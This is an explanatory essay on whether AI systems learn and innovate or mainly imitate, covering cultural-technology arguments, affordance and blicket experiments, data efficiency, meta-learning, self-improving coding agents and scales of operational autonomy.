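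Testers can also change the questions. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes three ways to do this: new examples of a familiar kind of task, tasks with a new structure, and tasks in which the familiar association leads to the wrong answer. Changing the number base in a sum is a simple example of a new structure. In base ten 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. The paper reports that when Wu and colleagues compared standard tasks with altered ones, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM all did worse on the altered versions, but GPT-4's performance fell much less than the others'. This suggests that all four relied partly on familiar material and that GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, relied on it least.

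The second premise of the supply claim is sound. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human text amounts to roughly 300 trillion tokens and that developers would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The first premise is weaker, because models can also improve through better training methods, practice against verifiers, and perhaps training on their own output. The supply claim assumes that models are below the threshold in Turing's comparison, so that progress fades once people stop adding ideas.

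### Large models as a cultural technology

The most developed version of the objection comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her collaborators. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, which helps people pass on what others have found out. They consider it a mistake to treat the models as individual agents and debate how intelligent they are.

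They distinguish imitation, which transmits existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation includes small extensions of what one already knows, such as inferring from using a short ladder that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. Innovation requires an inference that goes well beyond the examples. The two can conflict. Children often copy every detail of an adult's actions, including steps that have no effect on the result, which preserves a complicated technique but can also preserve its mistakes.

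Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and people can act on it without knowing how anyone makes the product. A large model likewise condenses an enormous body of text and lets people use and rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, described language models elsewhere as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

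Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle investigate the world as people do, but they claim that large models do not and that making them bigger won't change this. They also warn that a model trained to be accurate on average will be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in its data.

Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction with everyday objects. In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, and the choices are a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass, but tracing the teapot produces a circle. The imitation question was which object goes best with the compass, and the innovation question was which one to use for the task. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The table shows the percentage who chose the associated object for the imitation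 question and the useful one for the innovation question.

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The oldest OpenAI model in the table, text-davinci-003, strongly supports their account. Guessing would have produced a score of about 33%, so the model was consistently choosing the wrong object rather than answering the innovation question at random. GPT-4's results are harder to explain this way, because it usually did not choose the associated object. Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, and that nobody took the children's lower score to mean that children can't innovate.

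Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems to avoid contamination, each with two tempting wrong objects. In one, the correct replacement for a broom was a wig. Asked to name only its choice, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points below people. Asked to assess each object first, it scored 85%, against 85.8% for 100 British adults. GPT-3.5's response was that a wig is not a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o's was that the wig's strands could work like bristles. In a second experiment with nine objects per problem, people scored 79.1%, GPT-4o 71.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.3%.

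The other test that Yiu and colleagues used is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, where any blicket turns it on, or a conjunctive rule, where all the blickets must be on it together. Four-year-olds worked out how it behaved by playing with it. The language models of the time were given descriptions of what the children had tried and seen, but failed to find the right kind of rule. Some of them cited the researchers' own published articles as the source of their answers, which strongly suggests that those articles were in their training data.

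Later models do much better. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), every language-model agent tested solved the two standard rules in every run. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests on a version with four objects and the invented word "nexiom". GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 disjunctive trials and 22 of 24 conjunctive ones. Among the adults, 48 of 51 succeeded with the disjunctive rule and 34 of 51 with the conjunctive one. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, succeeded in 11 of 24 disjunctive trials and 1 of 24 conjunctive ones.

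These results undermine the evidence that language models can't discover an unfamiliar causal rule, though they don't fully rule out recall. Psychologists have published blicket experiments since 2000, and a model could recall the structure of the puzzle even if the objects have a new name. Success in games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, is harder to explain as recall of any particular article. The comparison with libraries is also weaker for these games, because even a library with every book about mazes can't try a key, notice that a wall has moved and revise its idea of the rules.

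Whether or not models can also discover things, the view still explains why they tend to produce conventional output, and why the people who write, rate and edit their training material have a claim to some of the proceeds.

### The reply that people borrow too

Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching contains a reply to much of the objection. We call people intelligent even though they, too, get most of their knowledge from others.

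In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) uses stories of stranded explorers to argue that humans depend on knowledge learned from others. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia. On the way back, they and their companion John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people lived without difficulty. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts that the Yandruwandha gave the explorers cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and when the explorers later prepared it themselves, they had not learned the steps that make it safe. They ate large amounts of it and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

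There are many similar cases. Sir John Franklin and 128 men died in the Canadian Arctic after 1845, in a region where Inuit had long raised families. In 1854 a party of 27 experienced American frontiersmen got lost in the rainforest of Panama and six of them died, though several species of monkey found plenty to eat there. Henrich told the Canadian research organisation CIFAR that we owe our adaptability to "our unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower".

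People often use knowledge from others without understanding it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that amounts too small to taste can cause serious harm over the years. A clever cook who shortened the procedure until the bitterness was just gone would slowly poison the family, so it is safer to copy the whole procedure.

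The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan notes in Scientific American that children now learn to program computers and teenagers pass calculus courses, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago. They can do this because they inherited more knowledge and their schools teach different things, not necessarily because they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

This reply works well against the credit claim, because if borrowed knowledge disqualified a machine, it would also disqualify a teenager who passes calculus. The reply doesn't work against the recall claim, because a teenager who had memorised the exam answers wouldn't know calculus either. Lupyan's point even gives some support to people who distrust exam results, because it implies that an impressive performance may reveal more about the culture than about the learner.

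### How far the comparison with people holds

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. A child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13, though estimates vary a lot between families. Companies rarely publish how much data they used to train their best models, but some developers of open models do. The table assumes three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words | Compared with the child |
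|---|---|---|
| Child up to about 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| Instella-MoE (2026), main training stage | 5.3 trillion | 53,000 times |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 270,000 times |

At the child's rate, it would take almost 700,000 years to hear as many words as Instella-MoE trained on. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, describes one effect of this difference in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). An image model could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl who had never drawn such a thing drew it at once. This is one anecdote about an unnamed model. Newer models may manage the drawing, but they may also have needed far more pictures than the girl did.

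However, the figures aren't directly comparable, because a large model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages, and a good deal of law and medicine, while the child learns one or two languages and how to get along with other people. A fairer comparison would measure how much data each needs to learn the same ability. The BabyLM Challenge does this for language by limiting the data entrants may use for training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the challenge's fourth round, with the usual limits of 100 million and 10 million words and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

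The results suggest that models can learn grammar from much less text than companies use. According to Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who help to organise the BabyLM Challenge, the first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by psychologically plausible means. Some leading entries went through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that imitating patterns of human language learning and recombining the data in new ways can both help. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) still described the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. That round limited entrants to ten passes over the text, and some entries still outperformed the best of earlier years. But a model that has learned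 grammar from 100 million words is still far from being able to hold a useful conversation about tax law, and nobody has shown that a child-sized dataset is enough for broad reasoning.

Children also receive much more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes, roughly four times as much as the text used for Instella-MoE. But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and blind children learn to speak without any of it. Turing cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as proof that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. So the quantity of sensory data can't fully explain how children learn from so few words.

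Evolution may explain some of the rest. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions the idea that training a language model is more like evolution than like a child's development, but identifies no experiments that bear on it. If that were right, we should count the experience of our ancestors as part of the child's data. But the human genome limits how much of that experience a child can inherit. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Evolution can give a child useful ways of learning, but it can't supply an explanation of calculus, as training text can.

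People and models also differ in their contact with the world. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) contrasts the text that models read with the conversations from which children learn, in which they can see and hear what people are talking about. A result from Gjerde and colleagues may reflect this difference. One of their problems was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the correct tool was a ruler. People got it right 80% of the time, while both GPT models nearly always failed, usually because they judged a ruler too blunt and chose a peeler. Someone who has pressed a ruler into something soft would know that it can cut.

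Samiei and colleagues measured how much people benefit from running their own tests. In the conjunctive version of their task, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched a record of somebody else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded. Pretraining most resembles watching the record, and people also did worse in that position. But a model can run tests once its developers connect it to something that responds, as GPT-5 did in the same study. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore a limitation of how developers train and use it, and they can change that.

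The comparison is weakest on where the culture came from. Every individual borrows knowledge, but people as a group began without writing, farming or mathematics and developed them all without borrowing from anyone else. Farrell and colleagues write that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". No group of machines has yet built anything comparable from nothing.

That difference matters for the ceiling and supply claims, which are about what happens when there is nobody left to learn from. It matters less for whether a single model is intelligent, because hardly any single person could pass the same test. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a population of moderately intelligent people who keep inventing, selecting and copying can produce things that no genius could invent alone. Even paper clips and dinner forks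 went through a series of worse versions. A fair test for machines would therefore involve a population of them. Experimenters could cut the population off from new human text, let its members build on one another's results for a long time, and measure whether their useful knowledge keeps growing or levels off.

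## Whether learning to learn counts as learning

A population of machines cut off from human text would still start with whatever ability to learn its builders gave it. Builders can design that ability by hand or produce it through meta-learning, which is training that makes a system better at learning. Suppose a system picks up a new task from five examples because it has practised on a million similar tasks. It may have learned the task quickly, or it may have done most of the learning beforehand.

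### An inner loop and an outer loop

The inner loop of meta-learning learns one task, such as telling two kinds of bird apart from a few photographs. The outer loop adjusts the inner loop so that it does better on other tasks of the same general sort. The aim of the outer loop is

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>T ~ p(T)</sub> [ L<sub>T</sub>( A(θ, D<sub>T</sub>) ) ]

Here θ is everything the outer loop can adjust, and p(T) is the distribution of tasks, which determines how often each task T comes up. A(θ, D<sub>T</sub>) is the learner produced by training a system with settings θ on a small amount of data, D<sub>T</sub>, from task T. L<sub>T</sub> is that learner's error on new data from the same task, and E is the average over tasks. The outer loop searches for the settings with which a little training on a task leads, on average, to the lowest error on new examples from that task.

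Ordinary training minimises the average loss L<sub>T</sub>(θ) across tasks, without a practice step. The resulting system is already good at the tasks, whereas one trained by meta-learning becomes good at them after practice.

The idea of learning to learn dates back to at least 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in his thesis evolving programs that would themselves improve other programs. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt collected work on the subject in their 1998 book *Learning to Learn*. According to *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), Thrun and Pratt defined meta-learning as an agent improving at each new task more rapidly, on average, than it did at past ones. By this definition, a program that gets steadily better at chess is learning but not meta-learning. It would be meta-learning if, after learning chess and draughts, it needed fewer games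 to become good at Go.

### Learning a good starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept the usual learning rule and let the outer loop choose only the weights from which learning starts. Their method, known as MAML, uses gradient descent in the inner loop, which means moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

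θ′<sub>T</sub> = θ − α ∇L<sub>T</sub>(θ)

The gradient ∇L<sub>T</sub> gives the direction and steepness of the slope, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then measures the error at the new weights θ′<sub>T</sub>, adds it up over a batch of tasks, and changes the starting weights θ to reduce that sum.

A model with a single weight *w* shows why this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the error is *w*<sup>2</sup> on task A and 4(*w* − 10)<sup>2</sup> on task B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at *w* = 8, where the sum of the errors is smallest. If the model instead takes one gradient step of size α = 0.1 on a task before its error on that task is measured, the best starting point is *w* = 2.

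| | Start at 8 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after one step on A | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Error on A | 40.96 | 2.56 |
| Weight after one step on B | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Error on B | 0.64 | 10.24 |
| Sum of errors | 41.6 | 12.8 |

One step on B covers 80% of the distance to the best weight because the slope is steep, while one step on A covers only 20%. MAML therefore starts near the best weight for A, the task that is slower to learn. Before any practice, its total error is 260, compared with 80 for the other starting point.

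Finn and colleagues used the method for fitting curves, recognising images from a few examples, and reinforcement learning. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent. It requires extra computation because the outer loop must calculate how changing the starting weights would alter the result of the inner step.

### Learning in a network's activity

In MAML, people still wrote the learning rule. Wang and colleagues let training produce the rule as well. They used a recurrent network, whose internal state, or memory, changes with every input even when the weights stay the same.

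Their simplest task was a choice between two slot machines, each with a fixed probability of paying out, drawn at random from 0 to 1. The network played 100 times in each round, then its memory was reset and it was given a new pair of machines. After each play, it received its last choice and the resulting reward as input. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 rounds. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs.

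The frozen network still tried both machines and moved towards the better one. Its best versions lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, though more than the mathematically optimal method. When the researchers removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance, so the network was using the rewards to choose between the machines.

They also trained it on two linked machines, where one pays out with probability *p* and the other with 1 − *p*. A run of losses on the left machine is a reason to play the right one, even if nobody has tried it yet. Standard methods use this connection only if somebody builds it in, but the network learned it from the training rounds. Duan and colleagues published a similar learner the same year. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that such networks came close to the best known algorithms on simple problems but had more trouble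 with complex ones.

### A network that predicts coins

Predicting coin flips is an even simpler task, and we can write down exactly what the network learns. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose bias *b*, the probability of heads, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network had to estimate the probability of heads before every flip, and its memory was reset between coins.

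The best possible predictor for this training can be calculated. A coin with bias *b* produces a given sequence of *h* heads and *t* tails with probability *b*<sup>h</sup>(1 − *b*)<sup>t</sup>. Averaging *b* over all coins, with each coin weighted by this probability, gives

∫ b<sup>h+1</sup>(1 − b)<sup>t</sup> db / ∫ b<sup>h</sup>(1 − b)<sup>t</sup> db = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After 3 heads in 4 flips, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. Nobody gave the network the formula for this estimate, but training moved it towards the same predictions. Only the counts of heads and tails matter, and the network's memory came to reflect this, with heads followed by tails leaving it in nearly the same state as tails followed by heads. The network adapted to a new coin entirely in its memory, with its weights fixed.

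Now give the ideal predictor a sequence that strictly alternates.

| Flips so far | Estimated probability of heads | Next flip |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | heads |
| H | 0.67 | tails |
| HT | 0.50 | heads |
| HTH | 0.60 | tails |
| HTHT | 0.50 | heads |
| HTHTH | 0.57 | tails |

A child would probably see the pattern by the sixth flip, but the predictor never detects it. Whenever it rates one outcome as more likely, the other comes up. Its reasoning is sound given its training, in which every coin had a fixed bias and each flip was independent of the last, so the order of results was irrelevant.

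A small change to the training would fix this. Suppose 1% of the sequences had come from strictly alternating coins, half of them starting with heads. After ten alternating flips, the ideal predictor would assign a probability of about 93% to the coin being an alternating one, and 97% to the next flip being heads. The learning ability therefore depends heavily on the mixture of tasks that somebody chose.

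The result applies to any mixture of tasks, not only coins. If a network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, the network will behave like the ideal predictor for that mixture. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on several prediction and slot-machine tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). The trained agents behaved like the ideal ones, and their internal computations were similar in that one could approximately simulate the other.

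### In-context learning in language models

The pretraining of language models has much the same structure as meta-learning, though nobody designed it that way. A model predicts the later words of a document better if it works out from the earlier ones what sort of document it is reading, such as a recipe, a list of football results or a proof in unusual notation. Its weights don't change partway through a document, so it has to do this in its internal activity, as the coin predictor does. Each document acts as a task, and pretraining is the outer loop. The result is in-context learning, which researchers first noticed on a large scale in GPT-3 in 2020. For example, a model given a few English words with their translations into an invented code may translate the next word correctly.

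There are three main accounts of how this works.

In the Bayesian account, the model has learned a huge number of possible sources of text, and it gives more weight to those that fit the examples in a prompt. This is the coin calculation on a much larger scale. Researchers first developed the account for small artificial problems, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to practical large models.

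A second account is that the network carries out something like gradient descent in its activity while its weights stay fixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises evidence that transformers, the type of network used in language models, closely matched gradient descent and related methods when trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples. It also cites a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best solution for a simplified one-layer transformer performs exactly one step of a form of gradient descent. Further layers can each add a step.

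The third account identifies a circuit called the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Doctor Varga" and the word "Doctor" appears again, the circuit makes "Varga" more likely. The circuit needs two layers and appears quite suddenly during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains mathematically how gradient descent builds it and shows that longer contexts delay its appearance.

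These accounts can be compatible, because the Bayesian one describes which answer the network computes and the other two describe how it might compute it. None of them has been confirmed for large models in general. Fitting straight lines is much simpler than following a legal argument, and an induction head by itself only copies earlier text.

There is also evidence against simple versions of the claims that in-context learning is Bayesian inference or gradient descent. Under a Bayesian predictor's own probabilities, its next estimate must on average equal its current one. For example, after 3 heads in 4 flips, the ideal coin predictor puts the chance of heads at 2/3. Another head would raise this estimate to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and the average weighted by their probabilities is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues tested several large language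 models for this property and found violations, including on coin flips. In the same year, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that reordering the examples affected in-context learning differently from gradient descent, which counts against treating the two as the same process.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, accept that limited data and imperfect training can keep a model from the Bayesian ideal. To test what a prompt can do, they trained networks on coins of every bias, then looked for a short prefix that would prepare the network for a new task. A prefix could prepare it for a coin with a bias of 0.2, since a suitable run of flips makes the network assign nearly all probability to that bias. No prefix fully prepared it for a coin whose bias might be either 0.2 or 0.8. Past flips can shift probability towards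 one region of biases, but they can't remove it from everything between two distant values. Further training of the weights solved the problem.

One of their results fits less neatly with the idea that the network has learned to learn. The most effective prefixes were arbitrary numbers fed straight into the network, rather than real coin flips. With such a prefix, even untrained transformers could become good predictors. Some of a prompt's effect may therefore come from steering the network's internal computations rather than from an ability the network gained through meta-learning.

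### Larger meta-learners

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was an early attempt to meta-learn over a vast range of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with their own goals and rules. A rule might make two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent tried each task one or more times. It kept its memory when the world was reset between trials, so it could benefit from experimenting in the first trial and using the findings in the next. With its weights fixed, it adapted to new tasks in these worlds about as quickly as human players did.

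The agent's learning ability was stored in its own weights. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues instead searched for a learning rule that could train other agents. Some of the same researchers had already found a rule in very simple worlds that also worked on Atari video games (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020). The 2025 team searched for the new rule, called DiscoRL, in the Atari games themselves.

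A reinforcement learning rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. In DiscoRL, the rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets that the agent adjusts towards. The rule started out random. Hundreds of agents learned with it in parallel, and an outer loop changed it in whatever direction would have made them perform better. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, so the outer loop could determine how they were used. By the end, some of these had come to predict large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

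The Disco57 version of DiscoRL came from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 from 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing rules on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover it. More environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

Every environment in Disco103's discovery set had a single agent and rules that did not change as it learned. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines what happens when Disco103 trains an agent whose teammate is also learning, so that a move that was good earlier may later be a poor one.

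### Programs that rewrite themselves

DiscoRL improves the inner loop but does not change its own outer loop. In 2003 Schmidhuber described a program, which he called a Gödel machine, that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible for almost any practical change, so the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces them with tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it as a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is a program built around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

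The system keeps an archive of all its working versions. In each round it picks a version, favouring those that score well and have produced few others. That version edits a copy of its own code, then the system tests the copy on programming problems and adds it to the archive. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. It also reports that progress soon stalled when the researchers made the original version do all the editing, or kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

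The design relies on versions that program well also being good at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that a version with a high score may still have descendants that perform poorly. The paper's system, a successor to that design, therefore judges a version by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this system's score as 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems.

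In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the reliance on programming. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that proposes improvements, and it can edit both. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds on two jobs: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows scores on test tasks that the agents never saw during the run.

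| | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagent clearly outperformed the original machine, but its lead over the hand-adapted one could be due to chance. The scores of zero also make the progress look greater than it was. The starting agent failed on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format, although the language model inside it could presumably judge papers to some extent.

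A more revealing experiment gave the hyperagents a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and allowed 50 rounds. The original improving part ended with a score of 0. When the researchers transferred only the improving part from the earlier jobs, the score reached 0.62, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the part that did the tasks. The improving part had acquired methods that were useful for a different job, such as recording which changes had raised the score, with notes on why.

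This is meta-learning in Thrun and Pratt's sense, because earlier jobs made later improvement faster. The result is weaker evidence that the process keeps accelerating. After 200 rounds of full self-modification, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 on the grading job and those without it scored 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

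### What people still supply

Someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning might say that these systems are intelligent, at least within their range. The coin predictor needs only a few flips to make a good estimate, and the Adaptive Agent needs a few trials. They might add that the source of this ability shouldn't matter, because people's ability to learn came from evolution.

Critics reply that the system still depends on people. People no longer tell it how to solve a task, but they choose the tasks it practises on, decide what counts as success in the outer loop, and stop the training when they are satisfied. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in the version presented at a 2026 conference, mentions "the human design of a suitable search space" as a limit of earlier meta-learning. Its successors still have similar limits. In the main hyperagent experiments, people fixed the tasks, the scoring,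 the language model and the method of choosing which version to improve next.

The critics are right about this, but how much it matters depends on how much of the answer the choices supply. Choosing coins of every bias in effect meant choosing the formula that the network would learn, whereas the people who picked 103 games for Disco103 could not have written down the resulting rule and would have learned something from it. A rule that outperforms the ones people designed is also a counterexample to the ceiling claim.

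One way to reduce the dependence is to generate the tasks randomly. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the DiscoRL procedure on a small scale with games made from random neural networks. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, and the player has four actions and 128 moves. One random network determines how the numbers change, and two others determine the reward, half of it for following a random strategy and half for the state the player reaches. Training on sixteen such games for 224.8 million steps turned a random learning rule into a useful one. The table shows average scores, where higher is better, for agents that then used the rule to learn six games designed by people. DQN is a well-known rule that DeepMind researchers wrote by hand.

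| Game | Random rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Training on random games thus improved the rule's performance on human-made games, though not enough to match DQN. The improvement was also unreliable, since two of the five agents did worse on Space Invaders than agents with the random rule. The comparison also puts Disco103 at a disadvantage, because Oh and colleagues developed it with larger agents that learned from images, while the agents here were small and had four million steps each.

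Gaspard also did not remove people entirely. A person chose the size and shape of the networks, the form of the reward and the number of moves. Before training, a variant of DQN played the candidate games, and only games on which it beat simple patterns of play could enter the set. The choice of games therefore depended on what a human-designed learner could learn. Because there was only one discovery run, it is also unclear whether more random games would close the gap or whether random games lack something that human games contain, such as rewards that come only after a long plan.

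### How the criteria classify a meta-learner

Chollet's version of the efficiency view is less favourable to meta-learners than it first appears, because his ratio counts everything from the outer loop as a prior. A meta-learner facing another task of a familiar kind is therefore like system C in the card-game example. Meta-learners score well only on tasks where their earlier training helps little.

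On the performance view, the outer loop does not count against a system. The coin predictor fails this criterion because it can only predict coins.

People who require a system to direct its own learning would reject all the examples here, but for different reasons. The Adaptive Agent chooses its own experiments within a task, but engineers decide when to train its weights and on what data. A hyperagent goes further by deciding how to look for improvements and what to record about them, but it can't change its task, its scoring or the weights of its language model.

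For those who object to a system's reliance on human knowledge, whether learning to learn counts depends on which kind of human knowledge they object to. DiscoRL had no human text or demonstrations to copy, but it learned from games that people had designed to be learnable and had equipped with scores. A language model's in-context learning depends on human writing from the start. Both fail if any use of human knowledge is disqualifying, but DiscoRL has a much stronger claim if the objection is only to copying human solutions.

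### Testing outside the training distribution

The efficiency view and its critics disagree partly about facts. If a meta-learner can only recognise the kinds of tasks it has practised, its training distribution limits what it can learn. If it has acquired a more general ability, it should make progress on tasks outside that distribution.

Coin flips could provide a clean test. The ideal predictor for coins with a fixed bias gives the ten-flip sequence HTHTHTHTHT a probability of 1 in 2,772, lower than the 1 in 1,024 from plain guessing. If a network trained only on such coins began to predict alternation after enough flips, even the best use of its training mixture could not explain that. A coin with a bias that never came up in training, say 0.7312, would not be a fair test, because training drew biases from the whole range between 0 and 1.

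Nobody can write down the training distribution of a large language model, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for such a model. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers would learn more by training a model themselves on data they can search, then testing it on tasks that differ more and more from that data. They might train it on puzzles about shapes and test it first on new puzzles of the same type, then on puzzles with an unfamiliar kind of rule, and finally on an invented system of arithmetic with symbols that appear nowhere in the data.

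At each distance, they would count the examples needed to reach a set level of skill. They would compare the model with fixed weights, a copy whose weights can change, and people new to the task. If the number of examples rose gradually with distance, that would favour the view that the model has learned to learn in general. If the fixed model stopped improving at some distance while the copy continued, the fixed model's in-context learning would look more like choosing among things it already knew.

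Both sides would have to agree in advance on which tasks lie outside the training distribution. Otherwise critics could dismiss any success by saying the distribution was wider than assumed, and defenders could dismiss any failure by saying the task was unfair. A model that passed would still have learned to learn by optimizing an objective that people wrote, so the result would not satisfy anyone who requires autonomy in learning.

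## How much AI systems now do without human direction

Autonomy in learning is still rare, but operational autonomy, the ability to finish a given task unaided, has grown quickly. This growth is hard to measure because people and machines now share a lot of work in ways that neither "autonomous" nor "supervised" describes well. For example, when OpenAI announced the solution to a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited 10,000 "autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians.

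### Scales of operational autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* describes three ways to grade operational autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system by how much of the work it does alone, using a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. Morris and colleagues grade it by the role the AI plays, and Feng and colleagues by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | Work the system does alone | Role of the AI | Role of the user |
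|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one automated task | tool | operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent |
| 2 | a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | consultant | collaborator, who works alongside the agent |
| 3 | most tasks, with a person making the critical decisions | collaborator | consultant, who gives advice but may be unable to take direct control |
| 4 | every task, but only in certain circumstances | expert | approver, whom the agent needs only when it is stuck |
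| 5 | every task, without oversight | agent | observer |

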